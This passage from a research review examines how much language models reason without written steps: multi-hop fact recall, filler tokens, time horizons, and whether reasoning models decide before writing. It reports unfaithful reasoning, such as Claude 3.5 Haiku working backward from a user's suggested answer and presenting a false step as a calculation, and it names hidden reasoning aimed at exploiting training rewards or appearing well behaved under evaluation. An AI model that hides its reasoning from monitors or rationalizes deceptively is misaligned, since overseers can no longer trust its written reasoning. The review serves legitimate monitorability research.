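This order can cause failures because models store facts in particular layers. Suppose a model stores Lennon's marriage in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12. It contains both facts, but by the time it identifies him, it has already passed the layer that could supply his marriage.

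Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that the models got wrong even though they could recall each fact separately. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model from there. This "back-patching" let the model attempt the second lookup again. Back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of these cases, depending on the model and position.

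These are best-case figures, because the researchers counted a case as fixed if any pair of layers worked. The direct evidence on timing is more mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared around layer 12 when the model failed and layer 9 when it succeeded. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed. A late first hop probably explains some but not all failures.

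### Weak second hops and shortcuts

In the earlier study *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) also found that the second hop was weaker. They gave Llama 2 models 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In this example, they measured how strongly the activations at the song title pointed to the singer, Stevie Wonder. Changes like naming "Superstition" instead of a song by someone else strengthened this signal in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

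To test the second hop, the researchers artificially strengthened the signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance. The first hop became more reliable as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the second did not. Results also varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, the evidence for latent two-hop reasoning was strong, with the expected effects in more than 80% of prompts.

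Counting correct answers can overstate how often a model combines facts, because the model can often reach the right answer without the bridge. For example, a prompt might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could also give that answer by associating Johansson with the United States, or by guessing a country that is often the right answer.

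Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to rule out two shortcuts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing. Models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions.

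The researchers then counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. The best of the 41 models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 8.4% of them correctly, and GPT-4o answered 7.6% correctly. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it answered 92.8% correctly.

The type of bridge made an enormous difference:

| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% |
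| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% |

About 96% of the test questions had a year as the bridge, so the low overall scores mostly reflect performance on those questions. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries may appear together, or already combined, more often in training data.

They also studied OLMo 7B, a small model whose complete training data are public. In 110 cases, the model learned both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It combined them correctly in 13 of these cases, although it had never seen the starting point and the answer in the same training sequence. So even a small model can occasionally combine facts it learned separately.

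### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Using invented facts removes most of the uncertainty about what a model has already read. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts about fictional characters, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing." For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. They used the other 243 pairs to test the models.

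All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance without written steps. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city no higher probability than a randomly chosen one.

The order in which the layers store the facts does not fully explain why models fail to combine them. If it did, facts spread evenly across the layers would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%, which is higher than observed. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first fact of each pair into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into later ones, but the model still failed. They also trained it to represent the bridge at the right point in the question. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

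The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success when the facts share a training document is weak evidence that the model reasons in two hops, because it can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly.

The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. After Llama 3 8B had learned that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favorite language. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled only about 65% of the real facts, so its score was nearly a third of the highest that could be expected. No text linked the invented people to these answers, so the model must have used the intermediate entity, such as Scala, to reach them.

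### Why invented and real facts behave differently

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge has to play two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to *produce* the word "Hay", but learning where Hay was born teaches it to look up a fact after *reading* that word. To answer the combined question, the model has to use the result of the first lookup as the input to the second, and a representation that is good for producing a name may be of little use for looking up facts about the person.

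Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own but only some of the facts in two-hop questions. The networks eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions even when the first fact had only appeared alone in training, but they always failed when the second fact had only appeared alone.

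Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn. In a single-fact question, the network has found the answer by about layer 5, and the layers above only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the network has found only the bridge by then, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this only for facts that served as second hops in training.

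Two results support this explanation. For single-fact questions, a linear formula reproduced almost exactly what the upper layers did, as expected if those layers only convert an existing answer. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. The researchers then trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as activations instead of words, without training on any two-hop questions. The network became much better at the questions it had failed.

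The same explanation fits the experiments with invented people. In the failed tests, the model had only seen the second fact, such as Hay's birthplace, on its own. A real fact, such as who created Scala, may have appeared in pretraining in many contexts, including some that described the language without naming it. If this is right, models should also fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented.

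Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also found that exposure matters. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97% of the individual facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as when a person's friend was born.

The researchers then added statements that combined two facts about some of the people. Accuracy on questions about these people that were not in the fine-tuning data rose to as much as 76%, but it never exceeded 2% for everyone else. The statements helped by themselves only if they left out the friend's name. The same pattern would appear if the models had memorized the combined statements, so the 76% may overstate their ability to combine facts. The failure on everyone else shows that the models had not learned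 a general method.

Both studies used small networks and artificial data, and neither shows that large language models fail for the same reason. Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that related facts in ordinary long texts might have the same effect as the statements they added.

Changing the architecture can also help. Zhang and colleagues looped their network by making its upper four layers share weights with the lower four. It then answered all four types of two-hop question, including those where neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question before, because any fact it could look up in the first pass through the layers was also available in the second. Back-patching similarly gives an ordinary transformer another chance to look up the second fact.

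### Progress since 2024

More recent models do much better on real facts. *Reading Between the Dots* builds on tests from January 2026, in which Greenblatt measured how well models could answer chained questions immediately. The questions linked facts that rarely appear together, such as ages at death, atomic numbers, Nobel laureates and the order US states joined the union. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have been right less than 5% of the time.

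One three-hop question gives a year as 1900 plus the atomic number of iodine and asks on what day of the month that year's Nobel laureate in physics was born. The model has to find the atomic number, then the laureate, then the birthday.

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions, so it was probably guessing on the three-hop questions. The table shows the results for two later models, with and without filler tokens (a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer).

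| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's score with filler fell by a little under half from two hops to three, and at the same rate of decline it would have answered about 19% of four-hop questions correctly. The actual drop was steeper, which suggests that the model runs out of layers, and not just that errors add up. However, the longer questions also used a different mix of facts, which may explain part of the drop.

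The scores depend on the choice of facts. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Users also can't turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but Gemini may occasionally have reasoned without the software returning the text.

Filler probably helps by giving the model more positions at which to attempt each lookup, and so a better chance of finding the bridge early enough. It doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. *Reading Between the Dots* reports smaller gains for two open-weight models on questions such as what the last letter is in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. The researchers could often read the bridge, here the capital's name, from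 the activations at the filler positions. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because the model can't start a lookup before reading the question.

### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out steps. Gao proposed two test questions for models available by 2026. The easier one asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

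The harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts. Gao's prediction therefore failed clearly on the easier question, but on the harder one only Gemini's results contradicted it, and Gemini had help from filler and worked examples in the prompt.

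On larger sets of similar questions, models were much less accurate when a question added a dependent step. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. A model can look up the two facts in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. Gao's harder question was easier than most of this kind because almost any model can give the number of faces on a cube.

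OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written reasoning, which suggests that progress has continued. On a set of questions that Sol consistently handled badly, Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. These questions were chosen to illustrate Astra's limits, so the results can't be compared with the success rates above. Astra's partly looped design may have contributed to the improvement, since looping helped the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to looping alone.

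### Recalling facts or chaining them

A model may fail a two-hop question because it can't retrieve the second fact from memory in time, or because it can't chain two steps at all. Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need to remember them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens.

The prompt gave three people's birth years, then linked three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three people. The whole problem was about 100 tokens long. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

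When the prompt stated a person's birth year directly, every model retrieved it at least 99% of the time. When finding the year took an extra step, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than chance, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. So ordinary pretraining on this scale barely teaches a model to chain two steps, even when the prompt contains the facts it needs. Allen-Zhu tested base models, and expects that larger ones may well learn the skill.

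Stronger models have evidently learned to combine facts without written steps. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing every fact it might need, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It can therefore chain several lookups in its activations, and much of its difficulty with ordinary trivia must come from recalling the facts.

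Similarly, fine-tuned GPT-4o could trace paths of up to five steps through graphs given in the prompt, but it couldn't combine two facts it had learned in fine-tuning.

Trivia questions may therefore be a poor test of the hidden reasoning that matters most for safety. Balesni and colleagues give the examples of working out how to exploit a flaw in a training reward or how to appear well behaved in an evaluation. The facts needed for such reasoning may be in the model's prompt, or the model may have learned them much better than the birthdays of Nobel laureates. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing the danger more directly, by having agents attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

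## Mathematics without written steps and the effect of filler tokens

Mathematics problems rarely depend on obscure facts, so a model's score on them depends less on what it can recall and more on what it works out before answering. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave models easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, released the month before, solved 45% of them. With filler tokens, again a count from 1 to 300, it solved 51%.

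In a second study that month, Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a strong student about 3.5 minutes. Minutes of human work may correspond to very few dependent steps in a network, so this result may leave less room for hidden planning than it seems to.

### Making a model answer at once

Greenblatt turned off the models' written reasoning and showed them ten example problems with answers but no working. Claude models let the experimenter write the start of the reply, so Greenblatt began each of their replies with "Answer:" to make the next token part of the answer. An answer of several digits still takes several forward passes, and each digit is fed back into the model, but the model has no room to write intermediate results.

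Gemini 3 Pro is harder to test because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt gave it 20 examples, which made it reason much less often, and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* notes that this unusual setup may have lowered its scores.

Experimenters also have to check whether a model is reasoning in the text it sends to other software. When testers turned off Opus 4.5's reasoning on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the model still had access to Python and reasoned in long comments in its code, and its performance seemed to drop only a little.

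The online service that runs a model can also affect the result. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of four-digit multiplications right through an online service, but 90.6% when run locally. The gap is as large as many of the filler effects researchers are trying to measure, though it doesn't show that the service allowed hidden reasoning.

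### Filler and repeated problems

Greenblatt's set contained 907 problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. Many required little more than basic algebra. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the 907 when it could write out its reasoning, so filler tokens provided only a small part of the benefit of written steps.

The six-point gain means about 54 more problems solved. Greenblatt compared results on the same problems with and without filler, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). The kind of filler hardly mattered. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of dummy Latin text. Stating the problem several times also raised its score to 51%, and for weaker models this repetition worked more reliably than filler.

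A reader suggested that the model might simply have treated the extra text as a sign that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt then changed how the prompt described the numbers. This had almost no effect on Opus 4.5's performance, although including the numbers did affect it.

Earlier models had not shown this gain. *Reading Between the Dots* describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which replacing a model's written reasoning with dots gave no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose. The oldest model to benefit measurably in Greenblatt's tests was Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. Greenblatt tested it with repeats but not filler.

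Not all newer models benefit from filler tokens either. In a study published in July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. The table shows some of their results with filler that counted from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
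|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but this result is unreliable. Experimenters can't write the start of Opus 4.6's replies, so the researchers warn that its scores may depend on which replies they could use. The reported margin of error suggests that the 91.7% was calculated from only about 80 replies.

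### What happens at the filler positions

*Reading Between the Dots* also tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on short chains of equations. A problem might give ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and ask for 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

To see where DeepSeek V3 computed each number, the researchers applied its final output step to activations in earlier layers. Without filler, the numbers appeared at the position where the model had to answer, from the inputs in earlier layers to the result in later ones. With 25 filler dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each number appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to give the model more positions for its usual computation, rather than a substitute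 for written steps.

The model also uses what it computes there. The researchers took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, such as the 81 above, and replaced the keys and values stored at 100 dots in one problem with those from the other. This changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases. Most of the new answers were simply wrong, but in 6% of all cases the model gave the other problem's answer.

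Filler can help even when the model can't use the filler positions to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, so those positions couldn't compute anything about the numbers to multiply. Filler still improved the model's multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers suggest that filler may help by changing how the model distributes its attention or by moving the answer to a later position.

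In Qwen3-235B, the effect of filler also depends on the rest of the prompt. Filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi lowered the model's multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's score to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped giving short answers. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show how much hidden computation the filler made possible.

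### Time horizons

The second study expressed models' abilities as a time horizon, using a method that the evaluator METR had developed for software tasks. The method fits a curve to a model's results, usually of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes, and β determines how quickly this chance falls as problems get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the chance is 50%.

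Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem. The horizon had doubled about every nine months across successive models. If this trend continued, a model released a year after Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of nearly nine minutes.

Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, but nobody timed actual students. If every estimate were twice the true time, the true horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If Opus 4.5 overestimated long problems by a larger factor than short ones, the doubling time would also be wrong. Greenblatt considered the estimates fairly meaningless for problems that take less than half a minute, which makes it hard to measure the weakest models.

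In its February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Greenblatt's problems and time estimates to measure its own models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had a horizon of about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt contained the problem five times. At the rate of progress Greenblatt found, about four months of model development would produce the same gain as repeating the problem.

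The two models came out about ten weeks apart, so the trend predicts an increase of only about 20% between them. The lack of a visible increase is weak evidence that progress had slowed.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview says the model's horizon was "much higher" with written reasoning than without, but gives no figure for either. It also says the model probably benefits from filler tokens to a limited extent, like other recent Claude models.

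### Minutes for a person, steps for a network

A time horizon in minutes doesn't measure how many dependent steps a model takes. A student spends much of that time reading, writing and doing small calculations one after another, many of which a network can do at once. For example, multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand requires 16 single-digit products. None of these depends on another, so a network could compute them all in the same layer before adding them up.

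Filler allows more of this parallel work. Greenblatt points out that it can help even with problems that have many dependent steps, possibly by making each step more reliable. Anthropic describes computation over filler as "almost strictly parallel" in its February report.

Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems give a better idea of the number of steps. They contain five to seven operations, some of which depend on the results of others. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them without written reasoning, whereas Opus 4.5 solved fewer than half without filler. The problems require at most seven operations in sequence, and can require fewer because a model can work on separate brackets at the same time. A problem that takes a student minutes might therefore take a network only a few sequential steps.

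Memory can shorten the computation further or replace it. Greenblatt first tried well-known contest problems, and Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of them correctly, whatever their estimated difficulty. This suggests it had memorized the answers, since it should have done worse on the harder problems if it was solving them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 also scored highly on the 2025 AIME without written steps, though most of the exam's problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributed the high score to problems and answers that had leaked into the training data.

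Greenblatt therefore chose less familiar problems, and Opus 4.5 did steadily worse on those it rated as harder. This is good evidence against widespread memorization of answers, but it doesn't rule out memorized methods. For example, a student may need several minutes to work out how to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, while a model that has learned the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only an addition, a multiplication and a division. The student's time then greatly overstates how much the model has to work out.

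### Whether the gain reflects planning

None of these experiments demonstrates latent planning, because the model writes almost nothing that a plan could shape before it gives the answer. Computing 81 on the way to 164 is a hidden intermediate step, but it doesn't require the model to represent 164 in advance.

Filler tokens could still help a model plan in a broader sense by letting it try several methods and keep the one that works. This would explain part of the gain on problems where the method isn't obvious. Greenblatt first described the results as very basic "meta-cognition", meaning that the model has some control over what it thinks about. A reader responded that the model might just try something different at later positions, which would improve its chances without deliberate control. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible and that another term would have been better.

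Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning to answer after filler tokens. Training made the model more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but hardly improved its accuracy on a single attempt. They speculate that the model might consider several candidate answers internally and use the filler for a kind of search. But they acknowledge that more varied answers would produce the same pattern, and they have no direct evidence that the model represents several candidates at once.

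Most of the evidence points to simpler causes than planning. Filler tokens also help on arithmetic and short equations, where the problem already specifies what to compute. Greenblatt's competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic. Filler helped even on problems where arithmetic was only a small part of the difficulty for a person, but arithmetic might still have limited the model's performance. Greenblatt concluded that the results were compatible with filler helping only with arithmetic.

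Choosing a method could explain at most part of Opus 4.5's six-point gain, and nobody has measured how much. Planning might also have contributed to the 45% of problems the model solved without filler, since it had to choose a method for those too. Problems with trivial arithmetic but several plausible approaches would be a better test, especially if researchers could find the rejected approaches in the model's activations.

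## Hidden decisions in models that reason in writing

The text that a reasoning model writes may produce its answer, or it may justify an answer the model chose before writing. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case computation and the second rationalization. In 2026, researchers found early decisions mostly on questions that models could have answered without writing, and late decisions mostly on tasks with several dependent steps.

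### Working backward from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced a clear case of rationalization in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute such a cosine without a calculator. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. The true cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. The attribution graph showed that Haiku had worked backward from the user's 4, using the 5 it was about to multiply by, to find a cosine that would give that answer.

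When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed Haiku computing the root. When Haiku had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it made up a value, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The written steps look equally reasonable in all these cases, so a reader can't tell from the text which process produced them.

The cosine example is backward planning, but the prompt supplied the target, as it does in path-finding.

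Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied suggested answers on a larger scale. They tested three models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions and added a hint that favored one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer inserted into the model's earlier reply, or a tag in the prompt. They called the reasoning "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option but would have chosen another without the hint. They left out cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint.

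A probe applied before the model wrote anything predicted motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano did from the full text, and a probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than both. The early probe may have detected uncertainty rather than a decision to switch answers, since a model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favored. The probes were accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and accurate again at the end. They worked well at the end even when the model rejected the hint, so their accuracy there doesn't show that the model relied on it.

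*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because a transformer does many things in parallel and any account in words has to leave some of them out. This is a fair objection to counting omissions as unfaithfulness, but it doesn't apply to Haiku's cosine answer, where the model presented a false step as a calculation.

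### Choices readable before the reasoning starts

Models also seem to make some choices early when nobody has suggested an answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

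They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a tool call gets a higher score than one without. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets. It dropped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The choice the probes read before the reasoning matched the one they read at its end more than 80% of the time.

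Being able to read the choice early is weak evidence that the model has already decided, because the probes may only have detected whether a suitable tool was available. Esakkiraja and colleagues got better evidence by steering the models toward or away from a tool call, using a direction computed from activations before the reasoning began. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's choice, with each figure based on 100 test cases.

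| Model | Requests | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the choice, so the effect is specific to the original direction.

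The steered models often invented reasons. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but when steered, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the reasoning in the When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on a category in 58 cases, and in 53 of those the reasoning relied on invented facts or intentions.

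However, the steering continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment shows that this direction influences the choice but does not show that the choice was final before the model began to write. The steered text probably helped change the choice, because the same steering worked much less often with reasoning turned off. On When2Call, it then changed Qwen3-4B's choice in 18% of cases instead of 49% when the aim was to prevent a call, and in 29% instead of 62% when the aim was to induce one. If the choice had been final before the reasoning began, turning the reasoning off should have made little difference.

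In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. The models were instruction-tuned but were not reasoning models. The probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing its steps. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with written steps | AUC of the early probe |
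|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where writing helped least. All five models had their lowest AUC on logical deduction, from 0.69 to 0.88. The pattern didn't hold between models on that task, where Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from writing and had the lowest AUC of the five, while Gemma 2 9B gained the most and had the highest. A weak model may not settle on an answer reliably, with or without writing.

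When Cox and colleagues replaced the written steps with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could mostly reach their answers without the text. But when they inserted misleading steps instead, more than half of the answers on the anachronisms task changed in every model. A model can therefore have an answer before it writes and still change it because of the text.

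Steering toward the opposite answer flipped many answers, more than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. It also produced false premises, such as the claim that the soccer player Lionel Messi plays basketball. But steering rarely changed the answer in the one reasoning model tested, so the causal result is weaker for reasoning models, which this question is mainly about.

### Answers that never change

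Researchers can also interrupt a model's reasoning and make it answer immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of reasoning, using multiple-choice questions, math problems, choices between tools and requests for a search query. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. In choices between tools, the answer almost never changed.

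This method shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, which isn't the same as what it has already decided. The interruption may cause the model to compute a new answer, or the model may guess and happen to match its final answer, as it would a quarter of the time with four equally likely options. Answers were also less steady than you would expect from the 32% figure. On multiple-choice and math questions, they changed and changed back within a few sentences about three times per response.

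Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, even if the model had not already chosen one.

### A short horizon within written reasoning

If models settled everything in advance, their final answers should be readable early on any task they eventually solve. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* tested this on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on those tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a sequence. It worked through the digits one at a time in writing. A probe for the final answer stayed near 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit:

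| Position in the written count | Small trained model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 51% | 52% |
| After the second-to-last digit | 51% | 51% |
| After the last digit | 97% | 94% |

The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model could have looked ahead by one digit, but there was no sign that it did. In another task, the model had to say whether two points in a graph were connected, and the answer became readable only once the written steps had traced a complete path or loop.

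On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the probes found some information about the answer near the start. But these early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning. The researchers therefore describe them as a vague impression based on familiar patterns rather than the result of a plan. This is plausible, although a probe may also recover only part of what the model has represented.

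The length of the reasoning was also hard to predict from the start, except on tasks where it depended on the length of the input. If a model starts with a full outline of its reasoning, that outline should indicate roughly how long the reasoning will be.

### An answer or the next word

A probe that appears to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the next word. Models often name several candidate answers while reasoning, and just before a model names one, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes at the same positions, one for the next candidate mentioned and one for the final answer.

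Han and colleagues used an artificial task in which a model follows chained rules to choose among several named candidates. Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% right when it wrote out its steps, but a probe for the final answer was at chance before the model wrote anything. The researchers then looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. There, a probe for which candidate the model would name next was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), while the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%).

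The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Probe accuracy was 18% at 16 tokens before that point, 39% at four tokens and 86% at one token. An experimenter who probed only just before the answer might conclude that the probe had found a decision. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B just before it wrote a wrong candidate, where the probe predicted the next mention with 86.7% accuracy and the final answer with 24.0%.

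The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned on, using questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. At one middle layer, the probe for the final answer beat the best constant guess by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat it by 23. These margins aren't strictly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing. But the final-answer probe beat a constant guess even before the text had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was detecting something about the model's choice and not just the correct answer.

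We can't tell what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of their probes failed to train. They also tried steering, but it failed a basic check. It should have changed the answer when applied just before the model wrote it, but didn't in any of 400 cases. Their results are a reason to be cautious about what probes measure, but they don't rule out early decisions.

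### How difficulty reconciles the results

Most of these findings fit together if we consider whether the model could have answered without writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasoning on MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that more often require several steps. The models were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer and had another language model judge from the text whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

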